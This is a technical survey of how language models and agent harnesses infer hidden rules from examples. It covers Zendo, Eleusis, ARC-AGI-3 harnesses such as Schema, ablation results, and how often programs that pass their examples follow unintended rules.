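Asking for the opposite is the safer choice, since it helped or made no difference for every model. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit, because QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved from 50% to 59% with this prompt while using fewer tokens per turn. Better questions are evidently only one way to improve, since turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though the model tested its guesses less severely.

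Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, partly because Wason's task probably appears in models' training data. In one game, the starting words were "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden rule was that they are animals. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of games, and between 66% and 82% of the tests by models without reasoning fitted their current guess. Across the 12 models, those that ran more tests fitting their own guess generally solved fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78).

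This correlation partly reflects the design of the games, which start with examples from a narrow category so that the first guess is usually too narrow. A task in which first guesses were too broad would reward the opposite habit. The strongest models also failed because they considered the wrong kind of rule, which no choice of tests can make up for. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

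Models must also decide when to stop asking. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested this with Eleusis, a card game in which players discover a secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", by seeing which cards it allows. On every turn, the model stated its best guess and its confidence. All the models were overconfident, and guesses stated with 80% confidence were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated and made few wrong announcements, but after finding the right rule it waited 3.5 turns on average before announcing it. A harness can avoid relying on stated confidence by accepting a rule only after it correctly predicts the answers to several new questions.

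### Choosing experiments for rules in words

The harness can also work out good questions when the rules are in English. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Zendo, a game in which a hidden rule determines which arrangements of coloured blocks are allowed. The player sees one allowed arrangement, tests seven more, and then judges eight new ones. GPT-4 Turbo proposed the rules in English and GPT-3.5 translated them into code.

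The system keeps a small pool of weighted rules. After each experiment, the language model rewrites the rules that fit the results worst and leaves the best ones alone. It then suggests experiments that might support or refute each rule, and the harness picks the most informative one. The researchers compared this with two simpler ways of choosing experiments:

| How the system chose experiments | Average score out of 8 |
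|---|---|
| The language model chose | 4.72 |
| At random | 5.84 |
| The harness picked the most informative suggestion | 6.55 |

Guessing would score 4, and people averaged 5.26. The language model was good at proposing rules but worse than chance at choosing experiments to test them. Its suggested experiments also added little, since the score was 6.55 whether the harness picked the most informative arrangement from those suggestions or from ten generated at random.

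The choice of question mattered more in Zendo than in CodeARC, where random inputs worked about as well as the best ones. Each answer in Zendo is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit, and the player gets only seven answers. Once the rules exist as code, ranking the possible questions takes almost no computing, so there is little reason to leave the choice to the model, even though newer models probably choose better experiments than GPT-4 Turbo.

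Revising the rules after each result also helped. A version that proposed and refined its rules using all the results at once scored 6.18. In a second task, the system had to find out which objects set off a machine. The version that revised its rules after each result completely solved 35% of the problems, compared with 15% for the version that used all the results at once, although there were only 20 problems.

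When a person answers the questions, these methods need some protection against mistakes. In Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, a single mistyped output eliminates every correct program in the pool. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested a version that allows each rule some exceptions, so that a contradicted rule loses weight but stays in the pool. If the harness is set to treat answers as 90% reliable, one yes-or-no answer multiplies the plausibility of a rule that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by nine, and later answers can reverse this. But in Zendo, where every answer was correct, allowing exceptions lowered the score from 6.55 to 5.35. When mistakes are rare, it may be better to treat the answers as correct and repeat any question whose answer rules out every program.

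## Working out the rules of an interactive game

The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without examples, so a player has to create its own by acting. Each example records the screen before an action, the action, and the screen after it. A hypothesis about the game is a program that takes a screen and an action and returns the next screen. Researchers often call such a simulator of the game a world model, and every example is a test of it.

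Suppose the player presses "right" and its square moves one cell and stops against a wall. The rule could be that each press moves the square one cell, or that it slides the square until something blocks it. Pressing "right" with several empty cells ahead would distinguish the two rules, and the calculation in the previous section would pick out that test. But the player has to reach such a position before it can run the test, and every action on the way counts against its score.

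### The price of an action

Ten members of the public tried each game in *ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline h for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player that completes the level in a actions earns

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

(The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit for a level, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, a player that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three, it scores 7%. Exploring lowers the score least on the first level, which makes up less than 5% of the score for such a game.

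Most people would score below 100%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games.

Only actions that affect the game count, not reasoning, running code or moves inside a simulator. An agent with an accurate simulator can therefore try thousands of moves there and make only the few that work in the game.

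### From WorldCoder to Schema

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, had a language model write one Python function to predict the next state of an environment and another to predict the reward. According to *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), WorldCoder revised these functions to agree with recorded experience, while favouring versions in which a plan could reach the goal. It used REx, the selection method described earlier, to choose which version to repair. Code World Models, also from 2024, learned from existing recordings of play and used a tree search to explore possible revisions.

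In these systems, a fixed procedure determined when to revise the code, and the model typically started from a ready-made description of the environment's state. An ARC-AGI-3 player sees only 4,096 coloured cells and has to work out which of them form an object. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, leaves this to the language model, which also decides when to experiment, revise or plan. A typical cycle has five steps:

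1. **Decide what the objects are.** The model writes code that turns the grid into objects with properties and positions. The code also keeps track of anything the screen doesn't show, such as what happened a few moves ago.
2. **Write the mechanism as a program.** The model adds rules for how each action changes the objects. Given its memory z, the screen o and an action a, the program P returns a predicted next screen and an updated memory.
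3. **Replay the history.** The harness runs the program on the recorded steps and lists every step where the prediction was wrong. The model revises the program and replays the history again, which also shows whether the revision broke anything that used to work.
4. **Plan inside the program.** The model sets a target, which may be the end of the level or a position where it can test an uncertain rule. A search algorithm then looks for actions that reach the target in the simulator.
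5. **Act, and stop at the first wrong prediction.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If the real screen differs from the predicted one, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

In one game, the player carries a symbol that must match the one at the goal. The model's program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. A replay of the 139 recorded steps confirmed that this was the program's only error. After the model added a rule for the colour change, the program reproduced all 139 steps. A search then examined 795 distinct game states, without taking any actions in the real game, and found a way to finish the level.

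The same cycle works on text games. In one game from the DiG-bench benchmark, the player must work out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d a hidden rule accepts. The game accepted "a", so the agent guessed that strings must end in "a". The game then rejected "ba", and the agent added that they must also start with "a". When the game accepted "ac", the agent guessed instead that a string needs more a's than b's. The results for three more strings fit this rule, and the agent then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

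Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which also let a model keep notes and run code. The table shows scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Coding tool | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
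| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 183 levels, using 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues also ran every test three times on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At medium effort, Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's average number of wins from 8.7 to 19.3. At maximum effort, the model averaged 18.0 wins without Schema and only 2.3 more with it.

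### Removing parts of Schema

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
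| Plans continue after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

The last version did worst because its harness kept carrying out a plan after one of the plan's predictions had failed. In one game, the player could refill its energy at stations that worked only once, but the program treated them as reusable. The first action of a 43-action plan revealed the mistake, because the station vanished when the player stepped off it. The harness carried out the other 42 actions anyway, and the player ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

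Replaying the history catches revisions that undo earlier discoveries. In a game about mirrored shapes, a revision made on level 3 changed how the program identified the selected piece. The program had been right about all 16 recorded steps from level 1, but afterwards it was right about only one. Planning helps even when the program is accurate. In the version of Schema without planning, the model had to work out a route by hand even though its program had passed all 252 checks. The model took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 in full Schema.

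The size of these effects is uncertain. In the main experiment, full Schema with the same model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 12 points more than it did in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the difference, because in the main experiment the model completed its last level in each of these games within 1,000 actions. If the difference is due to chance, then chance can change the average by as much as removing the replay did.

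### Text notes, programs and replay checks

Sergey Rodionov ran a larger ablation in June and July 2026, reported in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. It compares four agents built on Codex, each adding a requirement to the one before:

- **Text notes:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable model:** the agent must also maintain a simulator and planning code, organised however it likes.
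- **Simplification:** the harness also asks the agent at regular points, mostly between levels, to replace special cases in its model with shared rules.
- **Replay checks:** the agent also receives fixed templates for the simulator, along with programs that replay every recorded attempt. The simulator must reproduce each recorded screen exactly, cell by cell, apart from the frames of animations.

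All four agents could run Python, so the one with text notes could also write short scripts. Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average score, with the number of unsolved levels (out of 183) in brackets.

| Model and effort | Text notes | Executable model | Simplification | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
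| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The model and its effort level usually mattered more than the type of agent. The four agents' average score rose from 34.4 with the weakest combination of model and effort level to 72.5 with the strongest. Within each combination, the best and worst agents differed by 5 to 14 points.

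The agent with replay checks came first in all four settings, but its lead over the simplification agent ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. Requiring an executable model lowered the score in three settings, though in one of them by only 0.6 points. Rodionov suggests that building a simulator took effort away from playing the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where repeated rewriting may have damaged models of the game that were only partly correct.

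The replay agent also cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the agent with text notes, measured in tokens weighted by price.

These comparisons have three limitations. Each agent played each game only once per setting, so a single bad run can shift the average noticeably. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay agent scored 4.76 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. A perfect run there would have raised its average by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead over simplification in two of the four settings. The replay treatment also adds templates, supporting programs and checks to simplification all at once, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Finally, all the games are public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

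Rodionov later tested two of the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a slightly improved harness. At extra-high effort, the replay agent scored 98.97 and completed every level, while the agent with text notes scored 92.34 and missed five. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels, with the replay agent scoring 98.77 and the agent with text notes 95.97. The agent with text notes used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and its token cost was less than a third of the replay agent's. A strong enough model can evidently finish these games without maintaining a simulator.

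This seems to conflict with Schema's ablation, in which replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. But that change also left nothing to replay, search or compare with the real screen, so it removed much more than Rodionov's text-notes agent gives up. In both studies, a program was not useful in itself. In Rodionov's tests, an executable model without supplied checks usually did slightly worse than notes. In Schema, a program whose failed predictions didn't interrupt the plan scored lower than prose. Rodionov's replay agent had a tool that could interrupt plans, but its prompts never mentioned the tool, which may be one reason the agent's advantage was small.

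Newer models also build simulators without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game in PRO-LONG, a harness that keeps a full log of the history and lets the model run code. It wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Schema and a similar harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this log-based approach, with similar scores. For a strong model, a sensible starting point is therefore a complete log, access to Python and a rule that stops any plan at the first wrong prediction. Requiring a simulator is worthwhile if the agent keeps forgetting or breaking rules it has already found.

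### Comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games show how much a score depends on the harness. All of these runs used maximum effort:

| Harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% |
| Codex, as tested by Zeng and colleagues | 62.3% |
| Rodionov's agent with text notes | 96.0% |
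| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's agent with replay checks | 98.8% |

The standard harness provides no tools. OpenAI found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises long conversations. With these changes, the model nearly tripled its score and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

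The difference between the two Codex results is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues' baseline and Rodionov's agent with text notes both used the same model in Codex, with notes and code, but their scores differ by almost 34 points. Rodionov's harness prompts the agent to continue after each level and to analyse every failed attempt, which may explain part of the difference. Better prompts might therefore achieve much of Schema's advantage over its own baseline without a compulsory simulator.

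Scores on the public games don't show how well a system would do on new ones. ARC Prize made the public games easier on purpose, and keeps 55 games for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and another 55 for its contest (the private set). Designers can also fit a harness to the public games without meaning to. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. These are the main results on hidden games:

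| System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Adapted | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, contest winner, 2026 | Private | Its own | 72.6% |

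The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model only at high effort, and the contest result comes from Faisal. The adapted harness lets a model use its provider's memory features, as in OpenAI's experiment. The choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. At maximum effort in the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 100% in the adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one.

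Press reports have sometimes compared scores from different tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the easier public games and an adapted harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects another widely repeated comparison, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

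### What a perfect replay leaves open

A simulator that reproduces every recorded step is only known to match the game in the states the player has visited and for the actions it took there. For example, until the player first steps off an energy station, a program that treats stations as permanent and one that treats them as single-use will both reproduce the record. One of them will predict the result of that step incorrectly, but the record doesn't yet show which.

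A program can also pass by storing the recorded screens, just as a lookup table passes the examples in the list puzzle. Rodionov's templates let the agent patch screen details that its rules can't explain, but the replay programs report every patch as a warning.

The number of steps a program reproduces is a poor measure of how much to trust it. The Occam bound described earlier assumes random examples, but these steps come from actions the player chose, and many are nearly identical. Later levels also combine mechanisms in ways that earlier ones do not. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on the next.

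Acting on a plan reveals only some of the program's errors. If the program treats a wall as open floor, a search for the shortest route will often lead through the wall, and the player will discover the mistake on the first attempt. If the program treats open floor as a wall, the search will never go there. Every prediction can then be correct even though the player takes a long detour or finds no route at all. WorldCoder's preference for programs in which the goal is reachable helps against such false obstacles, because it favors programs that leave a route open over those that block every route.

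Correctly predicting new situations is stronger evidence that a program's rules are right than replaying recorded moves. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Zeng and colleagues recorded an agent discovering that the player slides on ice until something blocks it or the ice ends. The agent wrote this rule into its program, correctly predicted nine further test moves, and then reproduced all 2,638 steps recorded so far. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new icy room, added the room's layout to the program without changing the movement rules, and planned a route of 38 actions. The program correctly predicted the result of each action before the player took it.

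## How often a passing program follows the intended rule

Some programs pass the examples without following the intended rule. Researchers can automatically count those that get the held-out input wrong, called false positives, but they usually have to read the rules to find those that get it right.

### Measured false-positive rates

The rate ranges from a few percent to more than 40%, depending on the experiment:

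| System | Tasks | Given examples | Programs per task | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Search, GPT-4 | 100 ARC training tasks | usually 2–5 | 64, plus revisions | 1 task |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 400 ARC evaluation tasks | usually 2–5 | 2,048 in the main test | about 9% of passing programs |
| Hypothesis Search, GPT-4o | 100 list functions | 0–10 | up to 256 | 11–24% of searches with a passing program |
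| o3-mini | 1,114 CodeARC functions | 10 | 1 | about 42% of passing programs |

Wang and colleagues saw only one task on which a program passed the given examples but failed the held-out input. If this happened in the main version of Hypothesis Search, which solved 30 tasks, the rate was about 3%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The researchers warned that other kinds of task might produce more false positives.

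Li and colleagues ran a much larger search on harder ARC tasks and found that about 9% of passing programs were false positives. On about half of the tasks that had any false positives, most passing programs still gave the right output, so a majority vote would have selected it. The 9% is a share of programs, so a task with hundreds of passing programs counts far more than a task with one. Tasks with many passing programs are probably easier, so the false-positive rate on hard tasks is likely to be higher than 9%.

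A later experiment shows how much difficulty matters. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, ran Hypothesis Search with GPT-4o on 100 list functions. Each function had eleven trials. The model started with no examples, gained one on every trial, and had to produce the output for one new input each time. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times, which makes 5,500 searches. They also had a language model judge whether any of the 64 hypotheses in each search matched the true rule. Their published counts (which add up to nine too many) imply these rates:

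| Was a correct hypothesis among the 64? | Searches with a passing program | Wrong on the held-out input |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,338 | 85 (3.6%) |
| No | 1,039 | 740 (71%) |

The second rate is inflated, because on the first trial there are no examples to fail and any program may count as passing. If all 500 first trials are among the 740 failures, removing them still leaves 240 failures in 539 searches, or 45%. The same correction lowers the overall rate from 24% to 11%. A passing program was therefore very reliable when GPT-4o had thought of the right rule, but wrong about half the time or more when it hadn't. This fits the arithmetic of chance passes for tasks on which right programs are rare.

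The 42% for o3-mini comes from a much stricter test, since CodeARC's testing tool searches for counterexamples. An ARC program usually has to get only one or two new grids right. Some of the programs behind the lower ARC rates would probably fail a test like CodeARC's.

SOAR, the system that trains on its own failed programs, provides only indirect evidence. Pourcel and colleagues compared its majority vote with a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever at least one program gives the right output. On the training tasks, the vote scored 9.5 percentage points lower on average across their models. This gap doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because the right output may have come from a program that failed some examples. False positives were still common enough to be useful for training, and the researchers reserved one of four categories of repairs for programs that had passed every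 example but failed the held-out input.

### One held-out input is a weak test

Parab and colleagues also checked the programs that got the held-out input right, and the judge rated 45.4% of them as not matching the true rule. The share is probably lower among programs that passed every given example, because in about a quarter of the successful searches no program did, and the harness submitted the best one it had. The judge was also prompted to compare two descriptions in words, so it could reject a correct program that GPT-4o had written from a vague hypothesis. Even so, many wrong rules evidently give the right output for a single held-out list.

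People averaged 52.1% accuracy on the same functions, compared with 48.7% for GPT-4o with Hypothesis Search and 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly. GPT-4o got more functions right at least once, but people were more likely to keep getting a function right once they had solved it.

More held-out inputs make the test much harder to pass by accident. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts of ConceptARC. Each puzzle had three given examples and ten held-out inputs. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

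If, for each puzzle, a model either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, those two figures would be equal. If its errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, it would complete only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these two cases. It can't be used to work out how many errors came from wrong rules, because the models produced the grids themselves and may sometimes have known the right rule but misapplied it.

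Sometimes the task is flawed. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or examples that left the rule ambiguous. They corrected these puzzles before testing. The original ConceptARC also has a task with a misplaced cell in one of its examples, so a correct program would fail that example.

### The rules behind the right grids

In their experiment on 480 ConceptARC puzzles, described earlier, Beger and colleagues required o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state a rule along with each output grid. The researchers sorted these rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule had to capture the concept the puzzle was designed to test, and an incorrect one failed at least one given example.

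One researcher classified each rule and a second reviewed it. In a separate check, four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average. The researchers also applied these classes to rules people had written in Moskvichev and colleagues' original ConceptARC study, which had collected rules only for right answers.

This table covers right grids only. The models read the grids as text, used medium reasoning effort and could run Python.

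| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

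In program induction, testing a program on the given examples would catch the incorrect rules. If those and the unclassified rules are excluded, 22% of o3's remaining rules are unintended, compared with 21% for Gemini, 11% for Claude and 4% for people. These shares are a reasonable first estimate, at least on simple grid puzzles, of how often a program that passes the examples and gets the held-out input right follows an unintended rule.

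In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties using the arbitrary number that stood for each colour in the text, and removed the first two. This rule fit every given example but produced a wrong grid for the held-out input. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by number and chose the second, which happened to give the right answer.

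Unintended rules were much more likely than intended ones to lead to a wrong grid. The published percentages allow an approximate count:

| Model | Wrong grids with an intended rule | Wrong grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 275 (4%) | 61 of 137 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 221 (5%) | 48 of 105 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 of 276 (23%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

Some of these errors were slips, and models may resort to unintended rules mainly on harder puzzles.

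### Shortcuts that more examples may not expose

Some unintended rules use a feature that coincides with the intended one. In a puzzle about a stack of overlapping shapes, the answer depends on which shape is at the bottom. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. Partly covered shapes tend to have a low density. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also work on the puzzle's other held-out inputs, so adding those to the test would not have exposed it. A slightly different stack, with a thin shape on top, could expose it.

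Other rules succeeded because the output had few plausible forms. In one puzzle, the output has a cyan line along the top or down the right side, depending on the direction of a coloured shape. o3's rule instead checked whether the input already contained a cyan cell. A rule like this is right about half the time, so one held-out input isn't enough to distinguish it from the intended rule.

A third kind of unintended rule used only neighbouring cells. When the task was to remove noise from around solid objects, o3 gave each cell the most common colour among its four neighbours, which approximates the intended result without identifying any objects. In the puzzles on stacked shapes, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the text examples were unintended, compared with 52% in the puzzles on cleaning up noise and an average of 30% across all concepts.

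More reasoning did not make o3's correct answers more likely to come with the intended rule. In each of the four text settings (low or medium effort, with or without Python), between 27% and 33% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. But across those settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, and at least one of the three models stated it for 95%. A harness that collects several different rules therefore has a good chance of including the intended one, though it still needs a way to identify it.

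### When the rule is better than the answer

When the models saw the grids as pictures, their scores underestimated how well they grasped the rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. The corresponding figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. Besides misjudging the size of the grid, the models placed objects slightly off or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's classifiable answers and 77% of Gemini's. A harness could avoid some of them by converting the picture to numbers with ordinary image software and running the model's rule as code. A wrong grid is therefore not always a reason to discard the rule, because the model may have found the intended rule but misread the input.

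### How far these results apply to programs

Beger and colleagues studied rules stated in words, and a model could state a rule after reaching its answer in some other way. The grids nearly always matched the stated rules, which makes it believable that the rules produced the grids but doesn't prove it.

The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same class in every run on only about 55% of them, although the overall share of each class barely changed. There is no such doubt about what a program computes. But a model may choose different rules when it has to write Python instead of a sentence, so the share of unintended rules among programs could be higher or lower.

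The comparison with people is weak because they saw coloured pictures and could not have used the colour numbers, which the models read directly. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the claim that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction, and that this challenge doesn't depend on how people would handle the text. That defends their main conclusion, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. The results for o3 with pictures are better evidence, since 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Number codes are therefore unlikely to explain all the shortcuts, although a misread picture can also produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

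The other weakness is that the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, people's total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rules that could be classified, the total would be 9%. The lower figure seems more likely, since people often omit a description or write an unclear one just because they are in a hurry.

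Beger and colleagues stress that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. In a puzzle about extracting one object from a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a long procedure that finds the shortest repeating block of rows and columns and keeps one copy. They classed this as unintended because it doesn't mention objects, though a programmer might consider it sensible. A user needs the rule to keep working on their own inputs, and on ConceptARC the unintended rules often didn't keep working.

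### Newer models and human mistakes

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones score much higher on grid puzzles. A small experiment suggests that one of these newer models, GPT-5.2, still depended on the digits that represent colours. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every rule unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The experiment can't show whether the model was using numerical shortcuts or had simply had more practice with grids written as digits.

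Mondorf and colleagues examined models' internal representations of the puzzles as well as their answers. The representations clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, and less clearly by spatial concept, such as "inside and outside". Qwen3.5-27B solved more than 80% of the grids for "centre" and "extend to boundary", but only 33% for "count" and 36% for "same and different". These results cover groups of puzzles, so they don't show whether any particular answer followed the intended rule.

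The programs that LeGris and colleagues built to reproduce wrong answers show more directly where rules go wrong. The most common error was applying the right operation based on the wrong feature, for example recolouring a shape because of its position when the intended rule depends on how common the shape is. Such errors made up 45% of the human errors the researchers could reproduce and 64% of Qwen3.5-27B's. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 43% at low reasoning effort to 62% at high effort.

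Stronger models' errors also matched more of the examples. On the tasks that people and models both sometimes got wrong, 40% of Qwen3.5-27B's reproduced errors came from programs that matched some but not all of the examples, compared with 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may look more like reasonable rules and so be harder to notice.

People seem to make some of these mistakes by checking too little. Of the human errors on ARC's training tasks that fitted only some of the examples, 41% fitted at least the first example and then failed a later one, as would happen if someone found a rule early and stopped checking. A harness that runs the program on every example catches this mistake, but it can't catch a program that uses the wrong feature and still passes them all.

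Different people also make the same mistakes. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and allowed three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and 80% in an online group of 220. People often gave identical wrong answers, even when they had reached them in different ways. Agreement among people or programs is therefore imperfect evidence that an answer follows the intended rule. When several people give the same wrong answer, the task's designer has a good reason to add an example that rules it out.

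### Checking a passing program

The checks below are ordered by how much understanding of the code they need, from least to most. Running them all is probably worthwhile for a program that will process thousands of spreadsheet rows, but may not be for one that will answer a single puzzle.

The user can test a passing program on new inputs whose correct outputs they know. These inputs should have played no part in writing, repairing or choosing the program, and should differ from the given examples in ways that real inputs might. If correct outputs are hard to get, it makes sense to ask only about inputs on which several passing programs disagree.

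Changing labels that shouldn't matter can reveal that a program follows the wrong rule. Suppose a grid has four shapes of equal size, which from top to bottom are blue (1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule removes the top and bottom shapes, while Gemini's rule removes the two with the lowest colour numbers. Both leave green and yellow. If blue and green are swapped throughout the input, the intended rule leaves blue and yellow, which is the old output with the same swap applied, but Gemini's rule still leaves green and yellow.

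A program can also be tested by swapping colours in the input of a known example. The user doesn't have to supply a new answer, because making the same swap in the known output gives the expected result. Like the other tests on transformed inputs, this one can reject a correct program, in this case one whose rule names a specific colour, so a failure is only a reason to read the code. The same method works on text, for example by replacing people's names in a column with different ones.

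**Try edge cases.** Ties, repeated values, empty inputs, single items and objects touching the border often reveal choices that the examples never settled. Two programmers could both write "remove the smallest number" in Python and get different results:

| Input | `[v for v in x if v != min(x)]` | `x[:x.index(min(x))] + x[x.index(min(x))+1:]` |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 2, 7] | [4, 9, 7] | [4, 9, 7] |
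| [3, 3, 9] | [9] | [3, 9] |
| [6] | [] | [] |
| [] | [] | crashes |

Both programs pass the two given examples, but the first removes every copy of the smallest number and the second removes only one. The English rule could mean either, so the user has to decide which is right.

When reading a program's code, numbers, colours and positions copied from the examples are suspect, as is any branch that only one example uses. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run, can show which code no example has tested. It also helps to ask, for each condition, why the output should depend on that feature and not another that coincides with it in the examples. This question is most likely to catch the wrong-feature errors that LeGris and colleagues found.

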